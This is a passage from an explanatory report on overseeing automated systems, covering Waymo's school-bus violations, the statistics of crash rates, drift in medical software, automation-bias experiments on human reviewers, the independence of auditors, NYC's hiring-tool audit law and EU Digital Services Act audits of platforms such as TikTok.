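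The violations continued, and by late January schools in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 with cameras mounted on their buses (Blad 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At least four came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were running, but Waymo refused.

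One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update could hardly have prevented that. NTSB has not yet decided on the probable cause.

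Later in 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A regulator can also accept temporary limits while a company works on a repair. In another Waymo recall (NHTSA, 2026), the company had no permanent remedy ready, so it restricted driving in some weather and updated its maps.

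### Counting miles as well as crashes

Waymo has said that its cars are better around school buses than human drivers, and its safety chief noted that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. This comparison means little without the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus. If human drivers encountered one 10 million times and Waymo's cars 12,000 times, then human drivers, with 10,000 violations, would have broken the law in 0.1% of encounters, and Waymo's cars, with 24, in 0.2%. The true numbers could just as easily favour Waymo. NHTSA asked the company how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, which is the figure needed to make the comparison.

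NHTSA's crash reports have the same weakness, because the order does not require companies to report how far their fleets have driven. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by late 2024, but it also had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more data from them, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out. A company that rarely learns of its crashes can look safer than one that records them all. NHTSA also found that some companies had put their systems in the wrong category, so even the raw counts are unreliable.

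Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. In 2025 its own safety researchers published a peer-reviewed study comparing 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving. They calculated human crash rates from police records and estimates of the miles people drove on similar roads in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They also adjusted the human injury rate upwards because people do not report every minor injury to the police.

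Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about one-twelfth as many. This matches the "twelve times fewer" that Waymo's safety chief claimed in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% less common, but that estimate is much less precise because there were so few.

An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than Swiss Re's human baseline. Waymo employees helped write both studies and helped decide the adjustments, but the differences are so large that moderate errors in the human figures would not reverse them. It is less clear how well the results apply to new cities or later software.

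Neither study had enough miles to compare deaths. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is R per mile. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is

(1 − R)^m ≈ e^(−Rm)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below R, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate R would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−Rm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) ÷ R ≈ 3 ÷ R

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made this calculation well known in 2016. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

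m = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so the absence of deaths over that distance is weak evidence of safety.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The formula also assumes a constant death rate. Waymo's August release introduced a new fault within weeks, so miles driven with older software are only partial evidence about the current version.

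A company can instead estimate what a human would have done in a particular crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The estimate may be right, but it assumes that the human would have started at the same speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave there.

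### When patients or practice change

Medical software can get worse without anyone changing its code. A hospital may start treating older patients, buy a new scanner or order a blood test in different circumstances, and the patterns the software learned may no longer hold. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was producing false alerts. The model later did badly in a test that the university ran and published.

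A control chart is a simple way to notice such a change. Suppose a program flags 400 patients a month for a disease, and tests normally confirm it in 20% of them. Even if nothing changes, the monthly figure will vary by chance. The chart sets limits three standard errors either side of the usual share, p, for n patients:

p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n] = 0.20 ± 3 × √(0.16 ÷ 400) = 0.14 to 0.26

If only 12% of the patients flagged in a month turn out to have the disease, staff should investigate. Chance alone would put a program's result outside the limits in roughly one month in 370. A hospital that tracks 100 programs this way should therefore expect about three false alarms a year.

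The chart is slow to detect small changes. If the true share drops from 20% to 16%, each month's figure has only about a 14% chance of falling below the lower limit, so the hospital would take about seven months on average to notice. A cumulative chart, which adds up the shortfalls from month to month, could detect the same decline in about three months. Staff could not tell from it whether the program had got worse or the disease had become rarer.

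Both charts require knowing which patients actually had the disease. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that the correct answers may arrive late or not at all once a system is in use. A cancer that a scan-reading program missed may go undetected for years. In the meantime, hospitals can chart patients' ages or the share of patients the program flags. A jump in either is a reason to look more closely at the program, although it may still be working well.

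### Reports about medical devices

Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if they have to act to prevent a serious risk to public health. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

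In 1986, Congress's audit office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory four years later, so that figure can't be used to estimate today's rate, but the FDA still warns that under-reporting makes its database of reports unsuitable for calculating how often devices fail. A 2025 study by Boris Babic and colleagues found that nearly all the database's reports on AI devices concerned a handful of products. The other devices may have been very safe, or users may not have recognised or reported the devices' mistakes.

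Software errors are easy to miss because their effects can look like ordinary illness. A nurse will probably suspect an infusion pump that gives ten times the right dose, but if a program fails to flag a patient who then gets worse, the staff may never think of the program.

A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise doctors from FDA regulation as medical devices, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that even for the devices it does regulate, the FDA had largely relied on companies' own tests on limited data from past patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices once they are in use.

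Even when monitoring finds a problem, fixing it can be difficult because a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a scan-reading program on images from a new scanner and release the update only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours in a separate set of scans. Using the program to look for a different disease would normally need a new review.

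Such a plan speeds up repairs to a program that has drifted. It is less useful for changes the manufacturer did not foresee, which a hospital may be the first to notice.

### Harms without a report

An incident-reporting system can only collect reports of the kinds of harm its designers listed. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may lead to a patient's death without hitting anything. In July 2026, Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that federal officials had told developers to fix this problem. NHTSA's head threatened enforcement if the interference continued, although the national performance standard for driverless cars was still at an early stage, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the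 agency withdrew its proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency programme in June.

Some failures appear only in unusual conditions. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked other cars. Millions of miles of ordinary driving had provided little evidence of how a whole fleet would react at the same time.

The formula for deaths per mile also applies to serious harm per patient. If a program has advised on 10,000 patients without seriously harming any of them, its true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would seriously harm about 300 of every million patients.

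Operators can learn sooner by counting near misses, which are much more common than injuries. Waymo found its school-bus fault this way, before any child was hurt. But near misses predict deaths well only if the two have similar causes. A software update could reduce how often a fleet brakes hard and still introduce a rare fault that kills someone.

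## Experiments on human reviewers

Monitoring usually finds a fault only after a system has made mistakes, so many operators, including DWP, also promise that a person will check the system's decisions before they take effect. But reviewers can miss the system's errors or overturn its correct decisions.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and mistakenly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

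e × d > (1 − e) × f

If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer with d = 60% corrects 30 of them. If f is 5%, the reviewer also wrongly overturns about 48 of the 950 correct decisions, and the total number of errors rises from 50 to about 68. To avoid increasing the total, the reviewer could overturn at most about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

The same reviewer would be very useful with a worse system, because a less accurate system is easier to improve on. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the reviewer would correct 120 and introduce 40 new errors, leaving 120 wrong.

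The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency might accept more errors overall if fewer families went without money they were owed. The formula also covers only the cases that reviewers see. DWP's staff can undo a wrong flag but will seldom see a fraudster the model missed.

### Automation bias

People tend to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence should lead them to reject it. Psychologists call this automation bias and first studied it in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers.

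The computer's users made an omission error if they missed a problem because the computer had not flagged it, and a commission error if they followed a wrong recommendation even though their instruments contradicted it.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through similar scenarios. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember confirming signals that had not been there. An operator therefore can't tell whether its reviewers are checking properly just by asking them.

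In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

The last column of the table applies each group's accuracy to those 40 mammograms. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors.

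| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Expected errors in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

By this rough calculation, the two less experienced groups did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, and the most experienced group did only slightly better. That last group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they sometimes trusted the AI too little as well as too much.

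The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many they would have got right unaided. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the system was simulated. Radiologists may behave differently with software they use every day.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

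Experience may help less when software misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at those cancers.

### Whether people add anything to the system

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores for criminal defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm, so departing from its advice made their predictions worse on average. The recommendations reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but their effect on high-risk defendants differed by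 race.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found the same pattern across other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison depended heavily on which was better:

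- where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46);
- where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in their sample illustrates this, using the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

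This is awkward for human review, because organisations often adopt a system precisely because it predicts better than their staff do.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, and nearly all the studies were new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

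AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the update may contain mistakes. Its agreement with the 2024 analysis is reassuring. However, both analyses describe average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

### Reviewing a biased recommender

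Legislators often want human review to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to, either alone or with advice from one of two programs. The "generic" program used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" one ignored both.

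Each participant judged 12 pairs of applicants and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers told participants who had the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect women. Participants who had no program favoured women over men. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair program, and those who used the generic one favoured men. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one, and the fair program did not remove their bias about nationality.

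Participants did not follow either program closely. The shorter paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that an applicant whose grade was two steps higher was chosen only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence of good oversight, since these participants often overrode the software and their choices still reflected its bias against women.

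Recruiters in another study did better, reducing an algorithm's gender bias without removing it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the algorithm's recommendations with the candidates recruiters picked from them. The picks scored 0.791 on a measure of gender fairness, while the recommendations scored no more than 0.699.

### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green went on to argue that requirements for human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed the reviewer's discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies expected of them.

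He worries more that a review requirement makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about errors by saying that staff have the final word. If something goes wrong, it can blame the employee. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

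Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate and fair in its own right.

Green supports the claim about legitimacy with cases rather than a count, so nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected a system without the promise of human review. His criticism of the rules themselves is harder to answer, because requiring a reviewer by law does not make d high or f low. He wants agencies to show evidence that both the algorithm and the planned review work, and to get public approval, before using them.

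The usual reply is that review fails because organisations give reviewers too little training, time or authority, and too many cases in which nothing is wrong. Green accepts that better design could help, but doubts that it can make up for asking people to check a system that outperforms them. Even his own account includes exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect. *Man and machine* also mentions a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Averages across all reviewers can hide the ones who do well.

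### Which remedies researchers have tested

In another simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were taught about automation bias made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. This makes sense because a warning about bad advice is of little use when the computer gives no advice. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

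Researchers have also tested time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, AI advice led an expert to change their mind about whether the share was above 25%. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Harmful changes were about as common with time pressure as without it, but the estimates were further off when experts had to hurry.

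Making mistakes easier to correct may matter as much as giving reviewers more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

Reviewers need the authority to override a system, but Green notes that officials in courts and child welfare mostly have it already. Some reviewers lack it, like the staff at Knight whose position monitor could not stop the orders. Telling people they are accountable seems to do little. Mosier and colleagues tried this with their pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

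Reviewers can also commit to an answer before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Doing so probably takes up most of the time the system was meant to save. DWP hides the risk score from staff, which takes less time and has part of the same benefit because they cannot copy the score.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. According to the same summary, they can make people rely too much on the software, and they help mainly when checking its answer is much easier than doing the task. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. In 2026, they found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but the experiments differed in other ways that could account for this.

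Better selection of cases looks the most promising in theory. Suppose the system in the first example can pick out its 100 least certain decisions, and that these include 30 of its 50 errors. The same reviewer, looking only at those 100, would correct 18 errors and add about four. The total would fall to about 36, whereas reviewing everything raised it to 68. But this works only if errors are concentrated among the decisions the system rates as least certain, and nobody would review the other 20 errors.

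There is little direct evidence for dividing work between people and AI. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The combined result of those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though it cannot show that the division caused them.

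An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping cases with known answers into their work. This is harder for discrimination, where people may disagree about the right answer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that European courts judge discrimination by context more than by statistics, so it may be hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to a system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt write in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They also doubt that the oversight rules suit AI agents meant to work largely without people.

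## Legally required audits and the independence of auditors

Lawmakers can require an outside audit rather than rely on an operator's own staff to catch its system's mistakes. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports many faults may lose the client. The best evidence of how much this conflict of interest matters comes from audits of factory pollution, because researchers can measure the pollution again to check what the auditor reported.

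### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory picks the auditor and agrees the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors skipped some samples. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

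With the regulator's help, the researchers tried a different system for two years in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of the 473 factories in the study, 233 joined the new system and 240 stayed in the old one, and chance decided which. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year;
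- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

A 20% chance of a recheck on each reading adds up to a large risk for an auditor who invents many. If the rechecks are independent, inventing ten readings carries a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance that someone will repeat at least one of them.

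The colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

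| | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the new system were more honest, but some still filed false reports. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Factories also polluted less under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations when researchers measured about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop. This makes sense because Gujarat's regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit. More honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

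In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully in the new one, so the results were not due to better auditors choosing to work in the new system.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Without rechecks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and if auditors were not randomly assigned, they would still win business by being known as lenient. A government that adopted only the cheapest change therefore could not count on the same results.

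The new system also did not stop factories from avoiding audits altogether. In both years, roughly 30% of the factories in each group submitted no report.

### Choosing, paying and rotating auditors

Other industries have similar problems. Raji and colleagues describe studies of car inspections in which owners chose lenient inspectors and tended not to return to emissions stations that had failed their cars. Stations that could sell their customers other services were also more likely to pass cars that did not meet the standard. In accounting, the best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. However, one study found that selling other services had no effect on the quality of experts' reports for companies facing a takeover.

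Auditors can also become lenient because they get to know the people they audit. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Rotating auditors could reduce this problem, but each new auditor has to rebuild the knowledge the last one had. Raji and colleagues give the example of a large platform's housing advertisements, where an auditor might need a lot of time just to understand how the data are organised. If a company's auditor changed every year, none might stay long enough to learn where to look for problems.

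Evidence from accounting is mixed. American law requires accounting firms to rotate the partner who leads a company's audit. One study found few benefits from rotation, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change of partner. This may be because the new partner noticed errors the old one had missed.

Rotation also does little to change who chooses the auditor. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. A lenient firm that had to leave one factory could find work at another that wanted a lenient auditor.

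Raji and colleagues would prefer a regulator to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay the auditor. They also suggest a board to supervise AI auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. Accountants that board could inspect did better work than those it could not inspect. But most of the accountants it could not inspect audited foreign companies, so the board may not be the only reason for the difference.

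A company has even more control over audits it commissions voluntarily. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired a consultancy that examined the documentation for just one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask.

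### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City took some of this control away from employers in July 2023, when Local Law 144 came into force. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the world's first to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must publish an audit every year and tell candidates about the tool.

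The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. If a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%), the impact ratio for women is 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination. DWP used the same lower limit for its benefit model. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

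The impact ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it covers only some of the problems a tool could have. The law requires it for sex and for race or ethnicity but not for age, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still produce perfect ratios. A tool that picked candidates at random would also do well, because the ratio does not measure whether the selected candidates are good at the job. Ratios for small groups are also unreliable. If only 20 women had applied in the example, selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio by about 0.17.

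Very few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, and the researchers then asked the employers to correct any mistakes. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that, of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice about automated tools.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law covers a tool only if it plays the predominant role in a decision, so employers can avoid the law by making sure managers play that role. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that the software may still influence those managers. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers stopped using automated tools because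 of the law. An outsider cannot tell any of these employers from one that uses a tool and ignores the law.

Most of the published audits had ratios above the regulators' rule of thumb. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad ratios have the most to gain from deciding that the law does not apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he concluded that enforcement was "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. RiskTemplate, a website for compliance staff, reports in *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) that his team found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had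 found one.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints cannot solve this problem, because applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It would probably also need a register of employers that use such tools. Gujarat's regulator also lacked a definitive list of the factories that needed an audit, though textile plants are much easier to find than software that sorts CVs.

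### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, has its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against those risks. An outside firm then audits the companies. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

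The platform chooses and pays the audit firm. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the firm cannot sell the platform related services for a year before or after the audit. The firm also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules reduce the temptation that Arthur Andersen faced, but a platform that dislikes a report can still hire a different firm for the next one. The Act also does not provide for random rechecks like those in Gujarat.

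Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the audits that platforms published towards the end of 2026. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI also audited the shopping site AliExpress, which had rated its own fraud risk as "very low". FTI concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods worked well enough.

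These cases are encouraging, but both companies had faced criticism before the auditor found fault with them. EU officials had called on Pornhub to check ages, and AliExpress had received a €550 million fine related to such goods. An auditor may find it easier to agree with a regulator than to report a fault that nobody else knows about. The published ratings cannot show how often auditors keep quiet about such faults. Finding out would take independent rechecks like those in Gujarat. Pornhub's second bad rating also shows that it did not change its policy after the first.

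In 2026, many auditors declined to give an opinion on matters that regulators were already investigating. KPMG did not assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, its compliance with transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of the shopping site Shein. The auditors explained that they could not see the investigators' evidence. An auditor can reasonably say what evidence it lacks, but these omissions leave platforms unaudited where doubts about them are greatest. KPMG could presumably have tested TikTok's reporting button without seeing the Commission's files.

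Comparing one year's reports with the next has also become harder. Meta combined its assessments of Facebook and Instagram into one document with 45% fewer pages and changed how it ranked risks. TikTok, Bing and several others also changed their measures.

The Act gives researchers a way to check platforms without being chosen or paid by them. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks, although a platform can object to protect security or trade secrets. If researchers could obtain the data an auditor had used, they could repeat some of the auditor's tests, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

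Platforms have not always cooperated. In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings on how TikTok handled researchers' access to public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers such access.

### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed broke the Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more people interact with one type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends. People can end up in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, which the Commission thinks can damage their mental health. It found fault with how TikTok had assessed this risk and what the company had done about it.

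EU investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because they thought the harm came from repetition. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that they obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" technique, which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, did not work. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. An official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

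The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed. The measures it has suggested, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, are:

- relying more on what users explicitly ask for;
- no longer using viewing time to choose recommendations;
- making the controls easier to find and use;
- testing the algorithm regularly.

The focus on viewing time fits Mosnar and colleagues' outside audit of TikTok, in which viewing time had the strongest effect on what the feed recommended. It is less certain whether the redesign would make people happier, and it might show them more views they already agree with, as Milli and colleagues' experimental Twitter feed did.

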